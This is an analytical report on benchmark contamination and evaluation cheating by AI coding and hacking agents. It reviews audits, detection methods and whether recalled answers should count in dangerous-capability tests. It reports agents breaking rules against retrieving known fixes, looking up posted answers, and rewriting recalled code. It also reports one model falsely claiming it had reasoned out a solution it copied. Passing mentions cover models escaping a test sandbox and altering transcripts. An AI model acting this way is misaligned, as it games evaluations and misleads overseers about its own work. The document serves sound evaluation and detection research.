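Anthropic did this for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and tried every threshold for the auditor's probability. At its reference threshold of 0.7, which it set low to catch doubtful cases, the screening removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

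The results do contain a sign of recall. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and the flagged problems came back, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same, but the older models' pass rates fell. The flagged problems were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. If the lead on SWE-bench Verified narrowed by the full 3.5 points and Mythos Preview's pass rate did not change, then Opus 4.6 solved only 41% to 61% of the flagged problems, depending on how many there were, while Mythos Preview solved about 94%. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder problems. But a model that was better at programming would also have a larger lead on hard problems, so we can't tell from this pattern how many it memorized.

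### Dupree's objection

Anthropic did not report how many memorized solutions its auditor catches. The programmer Dupree, posting as kmdupr33 in *anthropic-error*, wrote a simulation to show why this matters. It compares two models on 500 problems. The weaker model solves about 80% of them. The stronger model solves the same problems and about half of the rest, so its ten-point lead comes entirely from recall. The simulated auditor tends to score recalled solutions higher than the others, but the two ranges overlap. With the auditor's threshold at 0.7, the stronger model still leads by about 9.4 points on average.

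However, the simulation removes problems from each model's results according to that model's own scores, whereas Anthropic removes a flagged problem from every model's results. Anthropic's rule would cut the simulated lead from ten points to about 4.5, so its procedure is less error-prone than the simulation suggests.

The objection still holds for a less sensitive auditor. If the auditor's scores were unrelated to recall, the filter would remove problems at random and the lead would stay at about ten points whatever the threshold. Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold. The lead would persist in this way if it were genuine, but also if it came from recall that the auditor could not detect.

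For recall alone to explain Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the checks would have to have missed about two-thirds of the recalled solutions behind the original lead. That lead was 13.1 points, or about 65 of the 500 problems. After the screening, 425 to 460 problems remained, and the lead on them was at least 9.6 points, or at least 41 to 44 problems. Mythos Preview would need to have recalled solutions to that many problems that it could not otherwise solve and that Opus 4.6 failed, without either check flagging them.

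A miss rate that high seems unlikely if the model copied the gold patches closely, but less unlikely if it remembered the idea of a fix and wrote its own code. Anthropic could measure the miss rate by training a model on some gold patches and running the auditor on its solutions. Anthropic could measure false alarms with problems newer than the model.

Anthropic's other argument, which does not depend on the auditor, is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. A model can't recall questions it has never seen, so similar gains on these benchmarks would be better evidence than the screening. But Anthropic did not name the benchmarks or give their scores when it made the argument, so outsiders can't tell how similar the gains were.

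One public result supports Anthropic. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training cutoff, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. The test covered mathematical proofs rather than programming, and two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's. Even so, given this much improvement on new problems, memory probably does not explain most of the model's progress elsewhere.

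Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no separate section on contamination, but Anthropic may still be screening solutions.

### Endor Labs' audits

Endor Labs has published audits that use the log as well as the patch. The company sells a vulnerability scanner, as Asplund notes in *Endor Labs vs Snyk*, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that AI-written code is insecure. Each success it rejects as recall lowers a model's security score.

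Its test has 200 tasks, each of which removes some code from a real project and asks an AI agent to write the missing part. The removed code was once part of a security fix, but the instructions do not mention this. Functional tests check whether the new code works, and hidden security tests check whether it has the old vulnerability. The instructions forbid the agent to recover an existing fix from the project's history, the web or anywhere else.

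Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in the coding program Claude Code and confirmed that the agent broke this rule on 38 of the 200 tasks. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, attributes 33 of these cases to recall, four to fixed copies of the code still in the test environment, and one to the project's history. The pattern was similar across the other models and coding programs. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) attributes 137 of 182 confirmed cases, or 75%, to recall.

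Endor Labs calls all of this cheating, which is a harsh word for recall. Compagna acknowledges that human programmers also reuse what they have seen, and that instructions can't stop a model from remembering. Recall is excluded because the test is supposed to measure how well an agent reasons from the code in front of it.

Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, describes the checks that select runs for closer inspection. Any one of four findings is enough:

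- The log shows the agent searching the project's history, fetching the fix from the web or reading a fixed copy.
- The patch is at least 90% similar to the gold patch, or contains at least 70% of the part that fixes the vulnerability.
- The patch repeats comments or other distinctive details from the original fix, or the log contains language that suggests the agent remembered it.
- The patch passes a test that a correct solution would normally fail.

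A language model then goes through each selected log step by step and decides whether the agent recovered the fix or worked it out.

The last of these findings comes from faulty hidden tests that require details hardly anyone would guess, such as the exact wording of a long error message, much as one SWE-bench test required a function called `get_annotation`. Endor Labs leaves tasks with such tests out of its scores but uses them to detect recall. Five of Fable 5's 33 recall cases involved these tasks. Unlike with a randomly drawn marker, no one knows how often a model would pass such a test without recall, so Endor Labs treats a pass as a reason to inspect the log and not as proof.

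Some of the copied details are very specific. On a task from the numerical library NumPy, Fable 5 read one file and then reproduced all 34 lines of the gold patch exactly, including an unusual comment about "legacy behavior". On a task from Jinja, which generates web pages, it added notes listing the versions in which the original programmers had changed the code. On a task from python-rsa, a cryptography library, its comment cited a vulnerability by its public catalogue number, CVE-2020-13757, which appeared nowhere in the task or the project.

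The model would not have written that catalogue number by coincidence, but it could have learned the number from a security bulletin and then worked out the fix itself. The number is therefore better evidence that the model recognized the vulnerability than that it recalled the code. The 34 identical lines are better evidence of recalled code. When a task removes a long function, though, the model may remember most of it but not the few lines that made it secure.

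### Solutions that begin as the known fix

Comparing finished patches misses recalled code that the model later rewrites. Endor Labs discovered this while testing Claude Opus 5, as Compagna explains in *Best in Class, Novel in Method*. The company noticed the pattern in a task from the web library aiohttp, where a hidden test required a very specific error message. In this pattern, which the company now calls "recall-then-diverge", the agent writes memorized code or a distinctive string early in the run and then changes the code, so the final patch looks like independent work.

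Endor Labs now examines every edit the agent made. It measures how similar the code was to the known fix at the start and at its closest, and whether the similarity appeared suddenly. It also checks whether the agent wrote distinctive strings before it had read anything that contained them. As a result, Endor Labs withdrew credit for four security fixes that it had believed only Opus 5 could produce.

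The pattern was common in at least one later model. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports 17 confirmed cases for Claude Fable 5.1. Sixteen were recall, and 12 of the 17 began as the known fix and then departed from it.

This strengthens Dupree's objection, because Anthropic's auditor compared finished patches. If Mythos Preview behaved like Fable 5.1, a miss rate of two-thirds would be plausible. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differ and a rewritten patch may keep enough of the original for an auditor to notice.

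A model may also rewrite remembered code without trying to hide anything. A programmer who remembers a function from another version of a project would change it to fit the current one, and those changes may take real work. How much of such a patch counts as recall depends on whether the model could have worked out the remembered part by itself, and we can't tell that from the edits alone.

### How reliable are the verdicts?

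Endor Labs has no independent record of what each model has memorized, so it can't measure its error rates directly, but its tests of OpenAI's models give some idea of how it handles false alarms. The checks flagged seven of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and the inspection initially cleared them all.

One of the cleared patches was identical to the gold patch. It came from a Django add-on for registering users and consisted of two lines that set up a "salt" and a "signer" for protecting data. The agent had little choice about what to write, because the task description named both variables, the file already contained the method that calculates the salt, and Django determines how to create a signer. The log also shows the agent reproducing the error, making the change and running the tests.

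The decision not to count GPT-5.6 Sol's patch for a task from the web framework FastAPI as recalled looks less sound. Of the 15 lines in the security fix, 11 also appeared in the patch. Compagna argues that these lines used standard methods, and that the rest of the code reflected design decisions that "a recalled patch would not produce". But the later audit of Opus 5 showed that a patch can begin with recall and still end up different from the original, so the differences are weaker evidence against recall than they seemed. Endor Labs has since raised GPT-5.6 Sol's total from zero confirmed cases to one, but does not say on which task.

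*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives the updated total and reports that the checks flagged 16 of GPT-6 Astra's runs, all of which the inspection cleared. If the final inspection produced no accusations in 200 tasks, its false-positive rate for that model is probably below about 1.8% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, we would expect fewer than four false accusations in 200 tasks. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 38 cases for Fable 5, unless the inspection is much more error-prone with Anthropic's models. These figures don't measure how many recalled solutions the inspection misses.

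The number of confirmed cases is also a poor measure of what a model has stored. Endor Labs ran Fable 5 again in another coding program, Cursor, and *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 29 confirmed cases, 28 of them recall. The model had the same training in both experiments, so the difference in the number of cases must come from the coding program, chance or the inspection.

The scores would depend on how recalled solutions are counted even if every verdict were correct, as scores do when test questions leak. Endor Labs counts them as failures in its main ranking. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model's code passed both the functional and the security tests. The published percentages all fit a total of 179 scored tasks, so the last column can be calculated from them.

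| Model in Claude Code | Recalled solutions count as passes | Recalled solutions count as failures | Tasks with recalled solutions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% | 39.7% |
| Fable 5 | 31.8% | 19.6% | 23.5% |

Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by five points under the first rule and trails it by five under the second. Dropping the tasks with recalled solutions leaves the two models almost level. This last comparison is also imperfect, because it drops different tasks for each model. The claim that Fable 5.1 writes more secure code than Opus 5 therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule.

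### Looking up the answer

Five of Fable 5's 38 cases in Claude Code were answer lookup, in which an agent finds the solution during the test instead of remembering or deriving it. On a task from the business software Tryton, Fable 5 found an old build of the project that contained the complete fix and submitted an exact copy, including the error message. The log contained the command that displayed the old file. Without the log, the patch would have looked like a clear case of recall.

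A log can also provide evidence against an agent's own account. On a task from Mako, another tool for generating web pages, Claude Opus 4.8 opened an installed copy of the project and read the working code. It then wrote that this copy confirmed the solution it had "reasoned out independently", and copied the code character for character. Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the log for the copy to confirm.

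The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old logs for similar behaviour and published the results in late 2025. Some of the logs came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that require the agent to find a secret string called a flag. Many of the challenges come from past competitions, and people have posted solutions online. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used a posted solution to solve a challenge, and one in which o3 did. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters "HTB", which are part of the flag's format, and submitted the flag that appeared.

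On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found two cases in which o3 read a newer version of a project's code and learned how its programmers had fixed the problem. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in some projects' histories, but CAISI found no case in which it saw the reference solution to its own task. CAISI's staff confirmed every successful case by hand, but they warn that their AI reviewer may have missed others, so these counts are not reliable estimates of how often each model looks up answers.

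Lookup and recall require different precautions. Using a challenge written after a model's training cutoff prevents recall, but an agent with internet access can still look up the answer if someone has posted it. Cutting off the internet prevents online lookup but not recall, and an agent can still find answers left in the test environment. CAISI discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag in a configuration file left there by mistake.

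CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, checking their findings by hand and refining their instructions. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI told them the intended solution and whether the agent had succeeded. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewers because each sometimes makes mistakes. It decided to run its coding tests entirely offline and to limit internet access in its hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved websites.

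An evaluator can't block web access in a test of web search. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure information online, and some of its answers have leaked onto the web. After Anthropic improved its review of Claude Opus 4.6's logs, it found 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. When it blocked the leaked sources and reran these problems, the agents still solved eight of them, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a separate test with a single agent, the improved review found three cases that the original had missed.

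A model can therefore retrieve an answer it didn't need, and a larger audit by the makers of Cursor suggests the same. They examined 731 logs from SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the runs it passed. But its score fell by only 14 points when they deleted the projects' histories and restricted internet access, according to Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026). If the model had scored 80% before the change, about 50 of those points would have come from runs in which it retrieved the fix. A 14-point drop would then mean that it could solve most of those problems without the fix.

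Cursor sells a coding model that competes with Anthropic's, and Hyrax sells automated code review, so both have an interest in the result. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the audit, 20.7 points, according to gmagazine.

### Why recall is harder to find in a log

An agent can look up an answer only by running a command or opening a page, and the test software can record both. If a complete log contains no such action, lookup is very unlikely. Recall involves no separate action. The model writes a remembered line one token at a time, just as it writes a new one, and the log records only the line.

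Evaluators can also measure the effect of lookup by removing the source and rerunning the test, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp. Removing a memory from a trained model is harder, and asking the model what it remembers, as OpenAI did, doesn't show what it used during the test.

Logs still help to identify recall, mainly by ruling out lookup. If an agent writes a distinctive error message before it has read any file that contains it, then it either remembered the message or invented the same one. The evaluator still has to estimate how likely another programmer would be to write those words, just as with the patch alone. For an arbitrary message of 20 words, recall is clearly the better explanation. For the two lines in the Django add-on, the log can rule out lookup, but recall and independent work explain the match about equally well.

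Other signs in the log are easy to overrate. A model can remember a fix and then test it, as a careful programmer would, though Compagna cites a test that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the Django add-on as something that "a memorized answer would not produce". Failed attempts are better evidence of reasoning, especially if the model uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Even then, the model may be filling in gaps in a fix it only partly remembers.

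Anthropic has used the length of transcripts to estimate recall on BrowseComp. Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions correctly without tools or extended thinking. In some long transcripts, it reached the answer by working through possibilities from general knowledge. Among transcripts of no more than 5,000 tokens, 15.1% of the answers were correct, and Anthropic thinks this figure is probably a better upper bound on memorization. The bound is rough because a short transcript may contain a lucky guess or a quick deduction, and a long one may end with an answer that the model remembered from the start.

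## How easily can developers or models avoid detection?

Developers can avoid most tests for contamination fairly easily, and some do so without meaning to. Most tests rely on finding a question's original wording or unusual confidence in it, and ordinary steps in building a model can remove both signs. An investigator who sees only the finished model usually can't tell whether the developer hid test questions or overlooked them.

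Even developers who search their own training data can miss some test questions. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which presents an open model, describes a search for training examples that shared word sequences with a test or resembled it in meaning. The search raised many false alarms, including 11,874 apparent matches with SWE-bench that came from standard testing code in a single task. The developers removed 4,187 examples from a collection of about nine million, but acknowledged that such filters "cannot rule out all leakage".

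A developer can also leave part of the data unchecked by mistake. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of the 450 questions in a logic test shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 words or tokens) with the training data. The researchers had drawn test questions and training data from the same collection, but their script skipped that collection because they assumed they used it only for testing. Removing the shared questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model.

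*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which answers can reach a model. The question itself may leak, or the document it came from, or the outcome of an event the model is asked to predict, or many similar questions. An agent may also find the answer during the test. Keeping a test private blocks only the first route. In an audit of 41 documents, about half of them evaluation papers and the rest from seven organizations, two outside coders found none that addressed all five. The coders often disagreed about when a route applied, so the audit's finer counts are less reliable.

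### Deleted markers and reworded questions

A marker such as a canary string works only if it stays with the questions, and a developer can delete it. Golchin and Surdeanu's prefix-completion test has a similar weakness, because its prompt names the dataset. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishers can easily strip such names from training data. Canary strings and dataset names can also be lost without bad intent, since people who copy a question onto a forum seldom copy the labels around it. A randomized answer key would survive the loss of both, because the official answers are themselves the marker.

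Rewording the questions defeats many more tests. Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 that rephrased questions get past filters that look for shared word sequences. Training on such questions raised a model with only 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4, according to Angulo and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also proposed a similarity search that catches rewordings, but it requires the training data. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models Is (Too) Easy*, published by Dekoninck and colleagues in 2024, covers tests of the finished model. Lan and colleagues cite it as finding that a method based on token probabilities falls short under heavy paraphrasing.

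Lan and colleagues measured the effect on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose developer says the model was trained on the practice questions of GSM8K and MATH. They tested the model on the original questions and on versions that GPT-4o had reworded without changing the numbers.

| Test | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, reworded | MATH, original | MATH, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion from 40% of the question: overlap with the missing text (ROUGE-L) | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
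| Completion from 40% of the question: correct answers | 39.8% | 17.6% | 38.6% | 19.1% |
| Questions that the model predicts better than at least 90% of altered copies | 42% | 6% | 73% | 19% |

The completion figures use the best of 16 attempts. The last row comes from a method that counts a benchmark as contaminated when the share exceeds 85%, so it missed the exposure even with the original wording. A lower threshold would have flagged the original questions but probably not the reworded ones.

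A developer who wanted to inflate a score would usually train a model on reworded questions, and the model would then be tested on the originals. This experiment did the reverse, testing Qwen on reworded versions of questions it had trained on. The completion test should fail in both cases, because it checks for a different wording from the one the model learned.

Translation hides a copied question even better, since a German version of an English question shares almost no word sequences with it. A developer who trains on two languages therefore has to check for test questions in both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compared the more than 21,000 English training questions that accompanied its translated ones with its English tests and found no overlap. Because such a check compares each language only with itself, it would still miss a translated test question whose original was not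 in the training data.

### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) initially reported that the model beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. People then examined the published training data and found rephrased GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German.

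The questions were in a dataset called QA-base. The consortium had intended it to contain rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, so that the model would learn the usual test formats. Its software selected material labeled "train". But GPQA has no practice questions, and all of its test questions carry that label by default on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The consortium explained this in the third version of its report on the model, which The Decoder summarized on 24 July. The consortium also found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which it had used to evaluate Soofi S.

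The consortium had followed the model's scores during training and noticed nothing wrong. The GPQA score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but the rise was steady and within the normal range for other tests. Without a clean version of the model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the leaked questions. The consortium removed GPQA from the results of all the models it had compared, and their ranking did not change. Ellamind confirmed the results with private test data, but as one of the consortium's partners it had an interest in the outcome.

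The leak was almost certainly an accident, since the misleading label explains it and a consortium that wanted to cheat would have had little reason to publish the evidence. If the training data had been secret, outsiders would have had to find the leak by testing the model, and a prefix-completion test would have looked for the original wording instead of the wording in QA-base. The consortium now automatically checks its training data against its test questions. If that check looks for matching text, it could miss another batch of rephrased or translated questions.

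### Reinforcement learning after contamination

Later training can hide contamination even from methods that do not depend on exact wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested this on six mathematics and science benchmarks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a random half of each benchmark's questions, along with ordinary practice problems and worked solutions from a stronger model. They checked how well ten detection methods could tell the seen half of each benchmark from the unseen half, before and after further training with reinforcement learning.

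The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. LiRA compares the suspected model's predictions with those of a reference model, and requires the investigator to know what kind of data the developer used. The three simple probability methods, which include Min-K%, need no reference model.

| Method | Before reinforcement learning | After, on other questions | After, on other questions and the leaked ones |
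|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Three simple probability methods | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two methods that examine the model's output | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The last row includes the prefix-completion test, which did little better than guessing even at the start, perhaps because fine-tuning usually teaches a model to write the solution and not the question. After a longer run of reinforcement learning (156 steps on 10,000 practice problems), the simple probability methods fell to about the level of guessing. Wang and colleagues note that developers of advanced reasoning models use far more steps.

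The scores remained inflated after reinforcement learning on clean questions. Before this training, the contaminated model averaged 47.2% and a clean version 38.4%. After both models had the training, they averaged 45.6% and 40.5%. Wang and colleagues report the remaining inflation as 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with a clean model that had none. When both have had it, the difference is 5.0 points, down from 8.8. For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference fell from 7.4 points to 6.3. Some of the advantage may have disappeared along with the evidence of contamination, but most of it remained.

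Wang and colleagues trace the effect to how reinforcement learning changes the gap that detectors measure. A model's loss on an answer is lower when it gives the answer a higher probability, so:

gap = average loss on unseen questions − average loss on seen questions

Suppose a model's loss is 0.50 on unseen questions and 0.30 on seen ones, a gap of 0.20. If further training lowers these losses to 0.25 and 0.20, the gap falls to 0.05 because the model has become more confident about the unseen questions, not because it has forgotten the seen ones.

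Their theorem says that, for a small training step of size η, the loss on correct answers to a question changes by approximately:

change in loss ≈ η × (β − μ)

Here μ is the average push that training gives to correct answers, and β measures whether the push is stronger for answers with a high loss. The average push is larger for unseen questions because the model has more to learn from them. In simpler training methods, a larger β roughly cancels this difference. But many reinforcement-learning methods use clipping, which limits how far an unusual answer can move the model in one step. Correct answers with a high loss are more common for unseen questions, so clipping lowers β most for those, and their loss falls faster.

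The theorem assumes a simplified model and reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, whereas the main experiment used other questions, so the experiments with clipping switched off are better evidence. Before reinforcement learning, the simplest probability method had an AUC of 0.75. This fell to 0.61 with clipping, but only to 0.73 without it. A second algorithm gave 0.58 with clipping and 0.74 without. Four more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, so additional training alone does not explain the result. Since clipping is a common part of reinforcement learning, a developer who accidentally trained on test questions could hide the evidence just by following standard practice.

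### Contamination at the end of training

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models that could already reason, using only the leaked half of each benchmark, with worked solutions. This fine-tuning was the last stage of training, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Model | Average score before | Average score after | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 0.61 |
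| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 0.52 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 0.66 |

LiRA was still the best of the ten methods on average, but it was not much better than guessing. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unseen questions as on the seen ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned the underlying knowledge and ways of reasoning instead of memorizing particular solutions.

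If that is right, the detectors may have missed recall partly because there was less of it. A model that also solves more of the unseen questions has gained a skill, as Olmo 3 did from reworded MuSR questions, though the skill may be too narrow to justify the higher score. The experiment also only tests whether a method can distinguish two halves of the same benchmark. A method that compares the whole benchmark with a different test of the same ability might still detect the inflation.

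The average AUCs are less precise than they look because two of the six benchmarks are AIME contests with only 30 problems each. Half of each contest is 15 problems, so a few unusual ones can change the result considerably.

### Models distilled from other models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by training small Qwen models on solutions written by its larger model, R1. The 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. Anand gave the distilled model the same test, and it completed 2.6%. That is about the same as Olmo 3 (2.2%) and Qwen3-4B (3.0%), neither of which started from Qwen2.5-Math.

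When Anand used his looser score and kept only the flags that models from other families did not share, the two distilled models he tested had flag rates between 0.2% and 3.4%. An investigator who did not know their origin would have had little reason to suspect them.

The distilled models may have lost the exact wording of the problems but kept the benefit of having seen them. Kocyigit and Yildirim similarly found that further training brought back an advantage that had almost vanished. But their study did not cover distillation, and the R1-Distill models may have forgotten much of what Qwen2.5-Math had memorized. Anand therefore describes his result as "consistent with, not proof of" a missed case of contamination.

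His result concerns a contaminated starting model, but a teacher model can be contaminated too. If a teacher has memorized a test, its outputs may contain close variants of the questions, and a model trained on those outputs would be exposed without its developer ever handling the test. Lan and colleagues list this as one way rephrased questions can accidentally get into training data. The model being trained would have seen the teacher's wording, so checks for the original wording would probably miss the exposure.

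### How written reasoning can mask recall

A model may have memorized an answer and still work through the problem before giving it. Lan and colleagues showed this with GSM8K practice questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had been trained on. When the model could write out its reasoning, it answered 95.8% of the original questions correctly and 96.2% of versions with different numbers, so comparing the scores did not reveal the exposure. When it had to answer immediately, it got 42.3% of reworded questions right if they kept the original numbers, but only 33.2% of the versions with different numbers.

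Their Zero-CoT Probe, published in May 2026, uses this difference to detect contamination. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) It has four steps:

1. Write a version of each question with a new setting and new numbers but the same logic. For example, a question about a 12-inch stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch, becomes one about a 15-inch stack of five notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch. The average number of pages changes from 160 to 270.
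2. Make the model answer both versions immediately. With an open model, the investigator can begin its reply with "The final answer is". With a commercial model, the investigator has to ask for the answer alone.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on the two versions or, if possible, the probabilities it gives to the correct answers.
4. Convert the p-value of the difference into a confidence score between 0.5 and 1.

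A stored answer of 160 helps only with the original question, but a model that can do the calculation without writing it out should answer both questions correctly. The table gives the share of questions that each of two models answered correctly without writing any reasoning. Both models had trained on the MATH practice questions, and GSM1K appeared after their training cutoffs.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
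|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH (seen) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH (seen) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM1K (unseen) | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM1K (unseen) | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |

In a harder test, Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on six rewordings of each question in half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. On 1,000 of the leaked questions, the model immediately answered 26.7% of the originals and 16.7% of the altered versions. On the held-out half, the confidence score stayed between 0.55 and 0.64, close to the 0.5 that indicates no evidence. The probe therefore still worked after rewording and reinforcement learning, at least when the exposure was heavy. It also detected contamination in a model trained on a mixture of reworded and renumbered questions.

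The confidence score is easy to misread. Lan and colleagues calculate it from the p-value as follows:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

confidence = B / (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how strongly the result favours contamination. The formula applies when p is below about 0.37. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. These confidences are upper limits on the probability of contamination, assuming contamination was as likely as not before the test. If only one benchmark in ten were contaminated, a p-value of 0.01 would give a probability of at most 0.47.

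### Can strong models answer without visible steps?

One objection to the probe is that a strong model may solve a problem without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 immediately answered 37.6% of the altered MATH-500 questions, whose answers it could not have memorized from the originals. Comparing scores on the original and altered questions accounts for this ability, provided both versions are equally easy to solve silently. Human reviewers judged 187 of 200 pairs equally difficult, and the models did about equally well on both versions of unseen questions. But if a model could solve nearly all the altered questions silently, recall could barely raise its score on the originals, and the probe would not detect the recall.

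The probe is also weaker when the investigator has only the model's answers. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, the probabilities gave a confidence above 0.998, but accuracy alone gave 0.52. The output-only version would therefore have missed the best-documented case of contamination in this field. That version also needs more questions. In the Omni-MATH experiment, accuracy gave a confidence of only 0.58 with 50 questions and 0.89 with 200, so a single AIME contest is much too short.

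These limits affect the results for commercial models. GPT-4o answered 38.0% of the original MATH-500 questions and 32.9% of the altered ones, for a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 answered 39.6% and 37.6%, for a confidence of 0.55. GPT-5.1 may have seen fewer of the questions, or the probe may have missed its exposure, as it did with Qwen. Both models usually skipped their reasoning when asked, but Lan and colleagues warn that future models may not.

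A positive result shows that a model has stored a link between a question and its answer, but it doesn't show whether that link raises the model's normal score. When Qwen2.5-Math could reason, it did just as well on the altered GSM8K questions as on the originals, so the stored answers probably added little to its score on the originals.

### Do models disguise recall on purpose?

None of this evidence shows a model disguising recall on purpose. In the experiments on rewording and reinforcement learning, the researchers' training choices hid the contamination. Written reasoning can mask recall because it is another way to reach the same answer. Coding solutions that begin as a known fix and then depart from it look more like deliberate disguise, but the model may only have been adapting the code.

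These studies did not test for deliberate disguise, so they can't rule it out. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model might have this ability without ever using it to hide recall.

Records of a test run can also be altered. Angulo and colleagues report that investigators found altered transcripts after a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from the isolated environment of a hacking test. The incident involved a breach of the test environment, not remembered answers, and Angulo and colleagues caution that it supports no conclusion about intent.

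An experiment on intent would have to vary the model's incentive to hide copying. An evaluator could give a model the same coding tasks with and without a warning that graders will reject copied solutions. If the model began with the known fix equally often in both conditions but rewrote it more after the warning, the warning would be the likely cause. The evaluator would still have to rule out the innocent explanation that the model took the warning as an instruction to write the code differently.

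## How should recalled answers count in dangerous-capability evaluations?

Recall spoils a test of reasoning, but it may be part of what a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure. OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra received a flaw's description and fix but failed to exploit the flaw. It then recalled a different known flaw and used that one to run its own code on the target, which earns full credit under the benchmark's rules.

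One view is that a recalled answer should not count as a success. Evaluators test models on old flaws to learn what the models could do to software whose flaws nobody has published yet. A model that had memorized attacks on all 41 flaws could score 100% and still fail on a new one. The error would also grow as more solutions go online every year, because each new model could look more dangerous than the last without being any better at attacking new targets. Developers would then restrict models that add little to the threat, and could easily overlook one that adds a lot.

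The opposing view is that an evaluation should measure how much a model helps, whether it recalls its answers or reasons them out. An attack on a server does the same damage whether the model worked it out or learned it from a blog post. Human experts also rely on memory, and a virologist's advice can be dangerous even if she read it in a journal. Published knowledge can also be hard for novices to use because they may not know what to search for, while a model can supply the right detail in answer to a plain question. A risk estimate that excludes recalled answers would therefore be too low.

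Asking what the model memorized resolves much of this disagreement. A model that has memorized only which option is correct in a multiple-choice test can't help anyone in a laboratory, but one that has memorized a working attack can help someone break into any machine that still has the flaw it exploits.

### Which threats does recall make worse?

| Threat | Would a recalled answer help? | Suitable test |
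|---|---|---|
| A known flaw in unpatched software | Yes, if the attack works on the version in use | Known flaws, with recalled attacks counted |
| A new flaw | Only indirectly, by suggesting a technique | Flaws disclosed after the training cutoff, or not yet discovered |
| A published laboratory protocol | Yes, if the user could not have found or followed it alone | People working with and without the model |
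| Troubleshooting in a new setting | Partly, because the stored answer may not fit | Unpublished problems |

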